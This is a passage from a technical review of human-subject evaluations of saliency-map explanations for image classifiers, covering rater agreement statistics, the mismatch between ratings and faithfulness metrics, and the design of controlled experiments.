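Here $D_o$ is the raters' disagreement about the same items, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical ratings, a common measure of disagreement is the average squared difference.

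A low alpha can mean that raters disagree a lot or that they see little difference between the maps. Suppose two people rate three maps from 1 to 5, one giving 1, 3 and 5 and the other 2, 3 and 4. The average squared difference between their ratings of the same map is 0.67, and the average across all possible pairs of the six ratings is 4. Alpha is one minus the first average divided by the second, or 0.83. Now suppose one person gives 3, 4 and 4 and the other gives 4, 4 and 3. They are as far apart on each map as before, but the average across all pairs is only 0.53, so alpha falls to −0.25.

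An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) treats values above 0.8 as highly reliable and values below 0.67 as low.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) instead splits the variation in ratings into parts. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) gives this version for the average of $k$ raters:

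$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}{k}}$$

For saliency maps, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between maps, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variance. Setting $k$ to 1 gives the reliability of a single rater. *SCRIBE* (2026) explains that, for a simpler version of the coefficient, the value for one rater is the expected correlation between two raters, and the value for an average of $k$ raters is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters.

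### From one rater to ten

Dividing by $k$ makes the raters' individual quirks count for less. If $\rho$ is the reliability of a single rater, the formula for the average of $k$ raters becomes

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, the average of ten raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{10 \times 0.30}{1 + 9 \times 0.30} = \frac{3}{3.7} \approx 0.81.$$

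Five raters would reach 0.68, and reaching 0.90 would take 21. The formula held for real ratings of images in *Subjective Assessments of Legibility in Ancient Manuscript Images* (2021), where 20 people judged how legible old manuscripts were in photographs. The ICC was 0.668 for one rater and 0.976 for the average of all 20, as the formula predicts.

Averaging cancels only what differs from rater to rater. If everyone likes smooth maps, the average of a thousand ratings will still favour smooth maps. Suppose object match accounts for 25% of the variance in single ratings and faithfulness for 5%, the two are unrelated, and the other 70% is individual noise. The single-rater reliability is again 0.30. One person's ratings then correlate 0.22 with faithfulness, and the average of ten people's ratings correlates 0.37. Adding more raters brings the reliability of the average close to 1, but its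 correlation with faithfulness can't exceed 0.41.

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021), participants rated how justified the maps of misclassified images seemed, and the study calls the average rating the method's "reliability". That term can mislead, because an average of 4 out of 5 shows that participants approved of the maps, but not whether another group would give the same ratings.

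### Few coefficients for saliency maps

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), and studies by Kares and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues all tested explanations on people. None of the four, which had about 1,700 participants in total, gives an agreement coefficient in its main text. They report averages and significance tests, which can show that one group did better than another even if people within each group hardly agreed about individual maps.

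Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) report agreement in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They collected 633,000 ratings from 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37. The explanations came from 20 methods, 14 of them saliency methods, and five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. The researchers trained the raters in deep learning and explanation methods and met them weekly to clear up confusion, so the raters no longer quite fit the definition of non-specialists.

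The researchers used a weighted kappa to compare each rater's answer with the most common of the five answers. Like alpha, it corrects for chance agreement, and it weights a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Kappa was 0.85 when raters judged whether an explanation matched how they would explain the label themselves, and 0.73 when they judged whether it was easy to understand.

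These high kappas are too inflated to compare with an alpha or an ICC, because each rater was compared with the most common answer, which apparently included the rater's own vote. If five people answered at random on a five-point scale, each would match the most common answer about 46% of the time, but any one other person only 20% of the time. Training and weekly meetings probably also raised agreement, so untrained crowdworkers might agree less.

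Studies of other kinds of explanation report much lower agreement. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of a neural network on seven qualities, including comprehensibility and usefulness. The ICC averaged 0.066 for a single rater and 0.377 for the mean of all nine, and alpha averaged 0.021. Yet 78% of the ratings were within a point of each other, much as in the second example with three maps. The paper attributes the low coefficients to differences in how experts and others use the scale. If so, an ICC that ignored differences in raters' strictness should be much higher, but the published table includes only the ICC that counts them.

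*SalKG* (2021) reports how much raters agreed on whether saliency explanations helped with commonsense questions in text. Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for chance, was 0.21 for one kind of explanation and 0.13 for the other. Neither study asked people about saliency maps of photographs, so the figures show only that agreement can be low.

Agreement may also vary with the pictures. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept*, experts who rated visual and verbal explanations of bird classifications agreed moderately about sparrows but considerably less about blackbirds. Reporting a single coefficient for a whole study can obscure such differences.

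Some evidence concerns what people mark rather than how they rate. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) compared the regions that different players of the ClickMe game uncovered. After blurring, two players' maps of the same picture had an average rank correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of different pictures. If people judge a saliency map by the one they would have drawn, differences between their own maps should limit how far their ratings can agree. But the 0.58 measures how similar two players' maps are, and it can't be converted into an agreement coefficient for ratings.

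### Equal satisfaction, unequal estimates

Kares and colleagues compared ratings, task results and automatic metrics in one experiment. They recruited 175 technology graduates through Prolific and analysed data from 166. About half had never used saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method, for 12 ImageNet classes. After estimating the classifier's accuracy and predicting its answers, participants rated their satisfaction with the maps on eight items, and their trust in the maps and in the classifier on three items each.

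| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average miss in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
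| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Sparseness (lower is better, according to the study) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy (lower is better) | 10.5 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Based on the confidence intervals, satisfaction with Grad-CAM is unlikely to differ from satisfaction with either other method by more than about a third of a point. However, estimates of accuracy were off by 18.1 points with Grad-CAM, and the error was significantly larger with guided backpropagation (by 2.2 points) and LIME (by 3.2 points). For single images, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not significantly better than guided backpropagation.

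Participants were fairly satisfied with maps that left them only slightly better than chance at predicting whether the classifier would get a single image right. Nobody did the task without maps, so the experiment can show that one map was more useful than another but not that any of them helped. For example, if the true accuracies had all been between 50% and 90%, someone who answered 70% every time without looking at a map would never have been off by more than 20 points.

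Grad-CAM's lead may also come partly from how the researchers drew the maps. The Grad-CAM heatmaps lay over a clearly visible photograph, the LIME maps lay over a faint one, and the guided backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. The original photograph appeared above every map, but people in the LIME and guided backpropagation groups had to combine the two images mentally.

Guided backpropagation came second in the estimates but led on four of the seven automatic metrics. The metrics for faithfulness also disagreed with one another. Deletion blacks out the highest-scoring pixels first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes insertion as starting with a blurred image and restoring those pixels. Guided backpropagation was best on deletion and worst on insertion. Monotonicity, which measures how well the scores track the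 rise in probability as pixels return, also favoured guided backpropagation.

Kares and colleagues may have misinterpreted their sparseness scores. They take a low value to mean a concise map, but Kazmierczak and colleagues, who used the same software library, describe its sparseness score as the Gini index, which is higher for more concise maps. If both teams used the same function, guided backpropagation had the most concise maps by sparseness as well as by entropy, and it led on five metrics instead of four.

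The researchers then tested, separately for each method, whether each metric was associated with the error in people's estimates. Twelve of the 21 associations were significant, but only five were in the expected direction. People's estimates were more accurate for classes where more of the Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation map lay inside the object's box. A 0.1 increase in that share went with an error about 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for guided backpropagation. This makes sense, because participants had been told to judge the classifier by whether the highlights fell on the object. Lower deletion scores also went with more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME.

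Other results seemed to make no sense. For LIME, better insertion scores were associated with worse estimates, and for both Grad-CAM and LIME, people did better when the maps were less stable. Two of the seven unexpected associations would be expected if higher sparseness means a more concise map.

The significance tests probably overstate all of these associations. Each metric had only 12 values per method, one for each class, no matter how many people judged the classes. The statistical models allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If people misjudged one class badly for an unrelated reason, any metric that was unusual for that class could appear associated with their errors.

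### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people predicted an image classifier's answers. Saliency maps helped with a biased wolf classifier and with leaves, but not with foxes. The researchers also checked whether automatic metrics would have predicted these results. They recruited 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed data from about 240 in each experiment. Participants went through three sessions, each with five training photographs shown with the classifier's answer. After each session, they predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps.

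The measure of usefulness compares people trained with maps, $\psi^{(K)}$, with people trained on the same $K$ photographs without maps, $\psi^{(0)}$. It divides how often the first group matches the classifier $f$ by how often the second does:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The table gives the results over all three sessions.

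| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times image | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the wolf experiment, only Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps. In the leaf experiment, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for wolves but among the most useful for leaves. Both experiments used the same procedure, so a method's usefulness seems to depend heavily on what people need to find out.

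Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness as one minus the deletion score. Faithfulness had a weak, possibly negative, relationship with usefulness, and the least useful methods for wolves and leaves had some of the highest faithfulness scores. The researchers warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

The evidence for that warning is limited. The comparison has 18 points, one for each of six methods on each of three tasks. Six of them come from the fox experiment, in which no method helped, and the other 12 come from two tasks that used different photographs and classifiers. These results give reason to doubt that a better deletion score guarantees a more useful map, but they are too few to establish that faithfulness does harm.

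The researchers also tested two other explanations for why the maps failed with foxes. The first was the complexity of a map, which they measured by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful in one task, but complexity didn't explain the failure with foxes. The second was visual similarity. They used a program to estimate how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person, and greater similarity went with lower usefulness. This measure predicted usefulness better than the deletion score did, but there were only three tasks, so something else about the fox photographs could be responsible.

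### Correlations for individual pictures

Averages for whole methods leave few points to compare. Nguyen and colleagues instead correlated the scores of individual maps with how often people correctly judged the label. They used 150 photographs of everyday things and 150 of dogs, and measured automatically how well each map matched the object in three ways. The first was the map's IoU with a box around the object. The second counted a map as correct if a box around its highlighted region had an IoU above 0.5 with the object's box. The third counted a map as correct if its highest-scoring point lay inside the object's box.

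For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21. In every other case, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. People often decided correctly when the IoU was below 0.2.

The classifier had labelled all of these photographs correctly, so the right decision was always to accept the label. The analysis therefore tests whether a better match makes people more willing to accept a correct label, not whether it helps them notice a wrong one. People could also see the photograph and the classifier's confidence, so they didn't need the map to decide.

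The human scores were also noisy. About 160 people per dataset judged 30 photographs each, which, spread over five kinds of aid and 450 photographs, leaves about two answers for each combination. Two yes-or-no answers can only give an accuracy of 0, 50 or 100%. Noise of this kind weakens correlations by a known amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Suppose a single answer has a reliability of 0.20, so the average of two answers has a reliability of 0.33, and the IoU is measured without error. Even a perfect relationship would then produce an observed correlation of only 0.58. The observed 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.38, and the observed 0.07 to one of 0.12. Noise could make a moderate relationship look weak for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, but it is unlikely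 to make a strong one look weak in the other cases.

Kazmierczak and colleagues had five ratings for each of thousands of saliency maps. They estimated each map's faithfulness by changing pixels inside and outside the highlighted region and recording how the classifier's confidence changed. They then compared these estimates with ratings of whether the map matched the rater's own explanation. The correlation was 0.11 when they replaced pixels with black patches, and between 0.03 and 0.04 with three other replacements. These correlations were statistically significant because there were so many maps, but they are too small to be of practical use.

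### Poor measurements or different properties?

Noise in human judgments could explain some of these results. The correlations of Nguyen and colleagues rest on very few answers per photograph, and most studies don't report enough about agreement to calculate how noisy their scores are. But noise can't easily explain the results of Kazmierczak and colleagues. Even if the true reliability of their ratings were only 0.5 and the faithfulness score contained no error, correcting for noise would raise a correlation of 0.11 to just 0.16.

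The automatic metrics may also be unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) treats each image as a rater that ranks the saliency methods by a metric's scores, and uses alpha to measure how well the rankings agree. A low alpha means the ranking on the next image is largely unpredictable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) calls the inconsistencies found this way significant. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) adds that scores depend on how many pixels are changed at a time, what replaces them, and whether the metric tracks the predicted class or the true class.

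Biessmann and Refiano found in their work with faces that the automatic metrics did not rank the methods consistently or reflect which method helped people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) draws the same conclusion and recommends against relying only on tests without people.

The other reading is that the measures capture different properties and shouldn't be expected to agree. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this view because raters can't see inside the classifier. Their data support it. They trained a program to predict ratings from the overlay and the predicted label, without access to the classifier. Its predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.50 with the most common human answer on whether the map matched the rater's own explanation. When they used only this program's scores to weight the random grids in RISE, the resulting maps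 marked spurious areas and left out others. Raters' approval evidently depends considerably on features that a program can detect in the picture alone.

For ratings, this second reading is much more convincing. Someone who sees only an overlay can't tell whether it is faithful, so a high correlation between ratings and faithfulness would need some other cause, such as a classifier that happens to use the features people expect. *SalKG* likewise concludes that a poor match with human judgement doesn't imply a poor explanation.

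In prediction tasks, a map's usefulness should depend partly on its faithfulness to the classifier. A map unrelated to the classifier shouldn't help anyone predict it, and the heatmaps that Colin and colleagues made without the classifier didn't help. Once a map carries some information about the classifier, however, whether people can see and interpret that information may matter more than a further gain in faithfulness.

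Elisha and colleagues' results fit this account. They compared three methods that explain a classifier through visual concepts, such as a yellow beak. Fifty-eight participants saw a highlighted concept and picked the matching explanation from five. They were correct 72.1% of the time with the researchers' own method, ConEx, 58.5% with an older method called ACE, and 34.3% with another called MCD. ConEx also had the best insertion and deletion scores for concepts on the same network. However, MCD had better scores than ACE on both measures, even though participants did far worse with it. Matching concepts is also different from predicting a classifier's output, so the experiment can't show how much faithfulness contributes to usefulness.

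## How can a study separate the quality of an explanation from the look of the picture?

When people prefer Grad-CAM maps to plain gradient maps, they may be responding to better scores or only to smoother shapes. A study can separate these causes only if it changes one thing at a time. Most of the experiments described so far changed several at once. Researchers have used most of the remedies, but seldom in the same study.

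### One set of scores, drawn two ways

Most comparisons of saliency methods vary smoothness, colours and highlighted area together. In the 2026 noise study, Bhusal and colleagues also took each kind of map from a different classifier. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the same Grad-CAM maps as masks, contours and heatmaps, so any difference between the groups could not come from the saliency scores.

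A researcher could do the same for visual noise by rearranging scores. They would make a blurred copy of a speckled gradient map of 224 by 224 pixels, then divide both maps into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. Within each block, the pixel that scores highest in the blurred copy would get the highest original score, the second-highest pixel would get the second-highest score, and so on. Each block keeps its original 256 scores, but neighbouring pixels now tend to have similar ones. The original and rearranged maps use each colour equally often, and their masks reveal the same area at any threshold. This only works if the task doesn't depend on details smaller than a block, because rearranging the scores moves those details.

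A study that compares saliency methods should use masks that keep a fixed number of pixels, as Müller and colleagues did by keeping 5%. If masks instead kept every pixel above a fixed score, a method with broad maps would reveal more of the picture.

### Labels and easy pictures

People who know the correct label may not need the map. Colin and colleagues therefore left the true labels out of their training photographs, and Bilgiç and colleagues revealed the phrase behind a heatmap only after participants had answered.

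Hiding the label doesn't help if the map reveals the classifier's answer. For example, a method could put a red dot in the left corner for "wolf" and in the right corner for "husky". People could then predict every answer without learning anything about how the classifier works. Colin and colleagues prevented this by testing people on new photographs without maps. They also let participants look back at the training examples during the test, so that the scores would depend less on memory.

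Using only pictures the classifier gets right causes a similar problem, because someone who ignores the map and names the animal will always agree with the classifier. In the wolf and fox experiments, half the examples were errors, so this strategy would be right only half the time. Most classifiers in use are wrong less often than that, so a study should report results separately for the classifier's right and wrong answers, which lets readers weight them by a realistic error rate.

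Recording people's own answers before they see the classifier's also helps. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts someone as accepting advice only if they had first disagreed with it. For older data without first answers, it estimates acceptance by using a group that had no AI as the baseline and dividing the actual change by the possible change. If 60% of people recognise a picture unaided and 80% do so after correct advice, the gain is 20 of a possible 40 points, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

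### What the comparison group sees

A study can't show whether maps help unless one group sees no maps. A group that sees uninformative maps is also useful, because any heatmap might make people look more carefully. In the second session of the wolf experiment, people correctly predicted 66.2% of the classifier's answers without maps, 61.0% with heatmaps made without the classifier, and 85.7% with Grad-CAM. Looking more carefully is therefore unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's lead.

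Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their evidence is thin, since on leaves people did slightly better with uninformative heatmaps than with no maps, and on foxes the differences between groups were not significant overall. Uninformative maps should also look like the real ones, because otherwise the study changes the look of the picture as well as the quality of the explanation. Maps from another classifier, which Chu and colleagues used, look more like the real ones than heatmaps from an unrelated program do.

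Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, showed their comparison group 50 pictures sorted by how certain the classifier was, as a simple alternative to an explanation. The pictures showed two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differed in leg position. In ambiguous cases Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, and the classifier had learned to use this color difference. The group judged whether each of five features affected the classifier's decisions.

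Participants who saw sorted pictures were right 80.8% of the time. Another group saw pictures in which one animal gradually turned into another, and was right 84.5% of the time, which was not significantly better. A third group, given explanations based on visual concepts, was right 32.2% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The study didn't test saliency maps, but it suggests a stricter standard for them. A map should help more than sorted pictures, which are much easier to produce.

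### Specialists, and questions about trust

Computer-vision students can't represent non-specialists, and about half of the participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had trained a machine-learning model. Researchers can ask about such experience and exclude people who have it. Participants' knowledge of the pictured objects is harder to control, which is one reason to use invented animals.

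Careful screening also changes who takes part. Sixt and colleagues recruited people with academic degrees. In their main experiment, they excluded 145 people for reasons such as failing the comprehension questions twice, and later removed another 48 of the 240 who finished. The remaining 192 probably understood the task, but they may have been better than most people at reading explanations. Reporting the results with and without the 48 would show how much this mattered.

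Asking people whether they trust a system can't establish whether an explanation of it is faithful. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 participants. Some were shown misleading explanations, which named desirable features that the system had not used. People were 9.8 times more likely to trust the system with these explanations than without them, although it made the same wrong decisions in both cases.

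People can also notice a fault and not mind it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This makes the dog-breed ratings collected by Adebayo and colleagues harder to interpret, because someone who recommended a defective network may have seen the problem and thought it harmless. Asking participants directly whether the classifier relies on a particular feature would be better.

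### Acceptance can rise while discrimination falls

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose participants have learned how a classifier behaves and then accept or reject maps as accounts of what it used. Accepting a faithful map is a hit, and accepting an unfaithful one is a false alarm. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) gives the usual measure of discrimination, d-prime. The criterion $c$ measures how readily people accept, with lower values meaning that they accept more:

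$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[Z(\text{hit rate}) + Z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

The function $Z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50% and 0.52 for 70%. The study used these measures because its training session showed analysts 50 AI-generated pictures and only 7 real ones, so the analysts might simply have learned to answer "AI" more often.

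In a hypothetical study with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful maps, one group sees the plain maps and the other sees the same maps after sharpening.

| | Plain maps | Sharpened maps |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful maps accepted | 70% | 80% |
| Unfaithful maps accepted | 50% | 65% |
| All maps accepted | 60% | 72.5% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 57.5% |
| $d'$ | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| $c$ | −0.26 | −0.61 |

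For the sharpened maps, $d'$ is 0.842 − 0.385, or 0.46. Sharpening made people accept more maps of both kinds but made them slightly worse at telling the two kinds apart. A study that measured only acceptance would report a clear improvement.

A small study would probably miss the fall in $d'$. If all answers were independent, about 220 answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in acceptance, but the same chance of detecting the fall in $d'$ would take about 12,000 per group for each kind of map. A typical experiment would therefore find higher acceptance and "no significant difference" in discrimination, which readers could mistake for a good result. The usual formula for $d'$ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, and unequal widths could produce a difference as small as 0.06.

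Real data can show a similar pattern. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants accepted 73.3% of labels for unaltered dog photographs with Extremal Perturbation maps and 66.7% without a map. Yet over the whole dog experiment, they made fewer correct decisions with the maps. In the HIVE experiments with single Grad-CAM maps, people believed more of the predictions about birds than the ImageNet predictions, but they reached a $d'$ of only 0.15 for birds, compared with 0.42 for ImageNet.

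### Classifiers with a known right answer

To count hits and false alarms, a study needs a right answer that doesn't come from human expectations. Researchers can create one by training a classifier on pictures with a planted cue. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar did this systematically in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2022), using a set of tests called SMERF.

Its basic pictures are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule determines each picture's label. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 whenever there is a large box. Under a more complicated one, the label depends on the small box if there is a large box, and on the letter if there isn't. The team trained networks on seven rules, then checked what the networks relied on using new pictures that differed in only one object.

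SMERF measures what share of a map's total score falls on the relevant objects. If $e_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $R$ is the relevant region, this share is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} e_i}{\sum_i e_i}$$

and a map succeeds if it is above 0.5. Under the two simple rules, most of the ten methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. All methods did worse under the five complicated rules. Maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted practically every object whatever the rule, so no viewer could have worked out the rule from them.

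No people took part in these tests, but the results matter for studies with people, because participants who fail to find a planted cue may have misread the maps, or the maps may not have shown it. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, SmoothGrad maps of dog photographs resembled an ideal map of a planted tag almost as closely when the network did not rely on the tag (0.73) as when it did (0.76). *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view of whether some explanations can reveal cues nobody suspected, but it evaluates the explanations, not how people read them.

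A network may also ignore the planted cue. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the network relied more on the picture of a cab than on its caption, even when every caption was correct. Which map counts as "right" is also partly a convention. Under the complicated rule above, the absence of a large box helps determine the label, but a saliency map can't highlight a missing box.

### People's own choices as a yardstick

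Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, used more than ratings to measure agreement with a map. They studied blurred photographs, for which Grad-CAM may highlight a man instead of the fish he is holding. They trained a second network, DebiasedCNN, to classify blurred photographs and to reproduce the maps that the ordinary network gave for the sharp versions.

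In their first user study, 32 Mechanical Turk workers saw ten sharp photographs with labels. They laid a 5-by-5 grid over each photograph and clicked the squares that mattered most for the label. They then saw the blurred photograph with three maps: the ordinary network's map of the sharp photograph, its map of the blurred one, and DebiasedCNN's map of the blurred one. The team averaged each map within each of the 25 squares and correlated the results with the worker's choices. Workers also rated each map from 1 to 10.

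On blurred photographs, the ordinary network's maps agreed with people's choices only 21% to 44% as well as its maps of the sharp photographs did. The figure for DebiasedCNN's maps was 69% to 79%. Ratings averaged 3.1 to 5.0 for the ordinary network's maps of blurred photographs, 6.0 to 7.2 for DebiasedCNN's, and 7.8 for maps of the sharp photographs.

Workers chose their squares before seeing any map, so the maps could not influence their choices. Averaging within squares also removes most speckle, so a noisy map and a smooth one that highlight the same places would get nearly the same agreement score. If people still rated the smooth one higher, its look would be the likely reason. The study didn't make this comparison, but its method is well suited to it.

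Another 155 people each saw seven photographs, with one map per photograph. They divided their confidence among ten possible labels, rated the map, then saw the sharp photograph and rated the map again. With moderate blur, DebiasedCNN's maps reduced labelling errors from 18.2% to 9.5%. With strong blur, the maps didn't improve people's answers, but people still rated them more helpful, at 0.60 compared with −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. One participant praised a misleading map of a garbage truck, then saw the sharp photograph and realised that the map was "in the wrong spot".

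The paper calls a map faithful if it resembles the map for the sharp photograph, which is closer to what this report calls object match. If blur makes the ordinary network rely on the man, a map that highlights the man is faithful by this report's definition, and the paper acknowledges that such maps show what is important to the network. DebiasedCNN may rely on the fish, since it also classified blurred photographs more accurately, but people's choices of squares can't show whether it does. The paper also warns that someone could use the same training to make an unfair classifier look fair.

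### Ten photographs are a small sample

All participants in the first Debiased-CAM study saw the same ten photographs, and the analysis treated differences between photographs as fixed effects. The results therefore describe these ten well, but they are less certain to hold for other photographs, and adding raters doesn't solve this.

Suppose $P$ people judge the same $I$ photographs with two displays. The uncertainty in the average difference between the displays is roughly

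$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{P I}$$

where $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_I$ are how much the difference varies between people and between photographs, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining variation. If the difference in acceptance varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, ten photographs leave a margin of error of about 9 points even with a million participants. Sixty photographs reduce it to about 4. An analysis that treats both people and pictures as samples takes this into account.

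### Correcting a heatmap that people misread

A researcher who knows how people misread a display could try to correct for this. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tried it with text in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022). They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded according to its saliency score, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model. The scores were random and therefore unrelated to a word's length or meaning, so if length affected the ratings, people were misreading the shading.

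Word length did affect the ratings, as did the number of words in the sentence, how positive or negative the word was, and how many sentences the worker had already seen. Shorter words got lower ratings, perhaps because they have a smaller coloured area. The analysis treated both workers and sentences as samples. A repeat of the study with German sentences and 25 participants confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and sentence order.

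The team then used its statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made the colours paler or stronger to compensate. Sixty new participants saw sentences with the original colours, the corrected colours, or bars above the words. The correction stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment, but it replaced the effect of word length with a different one that distorted ratings just as much. The bars removed the effect of word length, probably because every word gets a bar of the same width. Most of the other effects remained with both the corrected colours and the bars.

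Neighbouring words make correction harder still. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that strong shading on "New" could make "York" seem more important in a phrase like "New York", and that strong shading on an unrelated neighbour could make a word seem less important. The pattern for phrases changed when the team used scores from a real model instead of random ones, so a correction fitted to one kind of score may not suit another.

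Such a correction probably would not carry over to images, because people have to decide for themselves where a patch of snow ends, whereas words have clear borders. The correct reading is also less clear. A long word is no more important than a short one with the same score, but some image methods give scores that add up to the classifier's output. With these methods, a large area contributes more than a small one with the same score per pixel, so correcting for area would remove a real difference. A corrected map also no longer shows the original scores, so anyone who reads the colours against the scale gets wrong values.

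Bar charts look more promising. A program could divide the photograph into a few regions and show each region's total saliency as a bar beside the photograph. Someone would still have to choose the regions, and nobody appears to have tested whether non-specialists read such bars more accurately than a heatmap.

### Does the laboratory resemble real use?

Planted cues may not resemble real failures. Sixt and colleagues point out that pictures with pasted backgrounds, such as a dog in a bamboo forest, look artificial and lead participants to suspect the background. Other cues are hard to recognise. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) tested a well-known set of pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Participants agreed well on the shapes (a kappa of 0.72) but poorly on the textures (0.29). If people can't recognise a texture, their failure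 to find it in a saliency map doesn't show that the map is poor.

A pilot can catch both problems. In *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the block animals, 43% of 30 participants discovered a planted colour bias without a saliency map and 47% discovered a bias in rotation, which left room for an explanation to help. But even a well-chosen cue is usually simpler than a real fault, and the SMERF maps got worse when the team replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums. A method that fails with an easy artificial cue therefore seems unlikely to do better in practice, and one that succeeds would still need testing on real faults.

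Users see the whole picture, including its colours and speckle, and if they misread it in the laboratory, they will probably misread it in use. This is a good reason to test the finished display as well as controlled versions. But if people fail, the designers still need to know whether to change the colour scale or the method. A study that crosses two methods with two ways of drawing them can test the finished displays and separate these two causes, though it needs more participants. Such a study need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one method on one task costs about 50 dollars, although Sixt and colleagues needed more than ten pilots to develop their design.

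### A complete example

Suppose a team wants to know whether removing speckle from gradient maps helps non-specialists notice that a classifier relies on the wrong thing. The team photographs mugs and bowls on kitchen tables, each scene once with a spoon and once without. It trains 20 small networks on pictures in which every mug appears with a spoon and no bowl does, and another 20 on pictures in which spoons are equally common with both. It then compares each network's predictions for the paired photographs to confirm which networks depend on the spoon. It also checks that a simple program can tell the two kinds of network apart from their maps, because people could hardly be expected to do so if the program couldn't.

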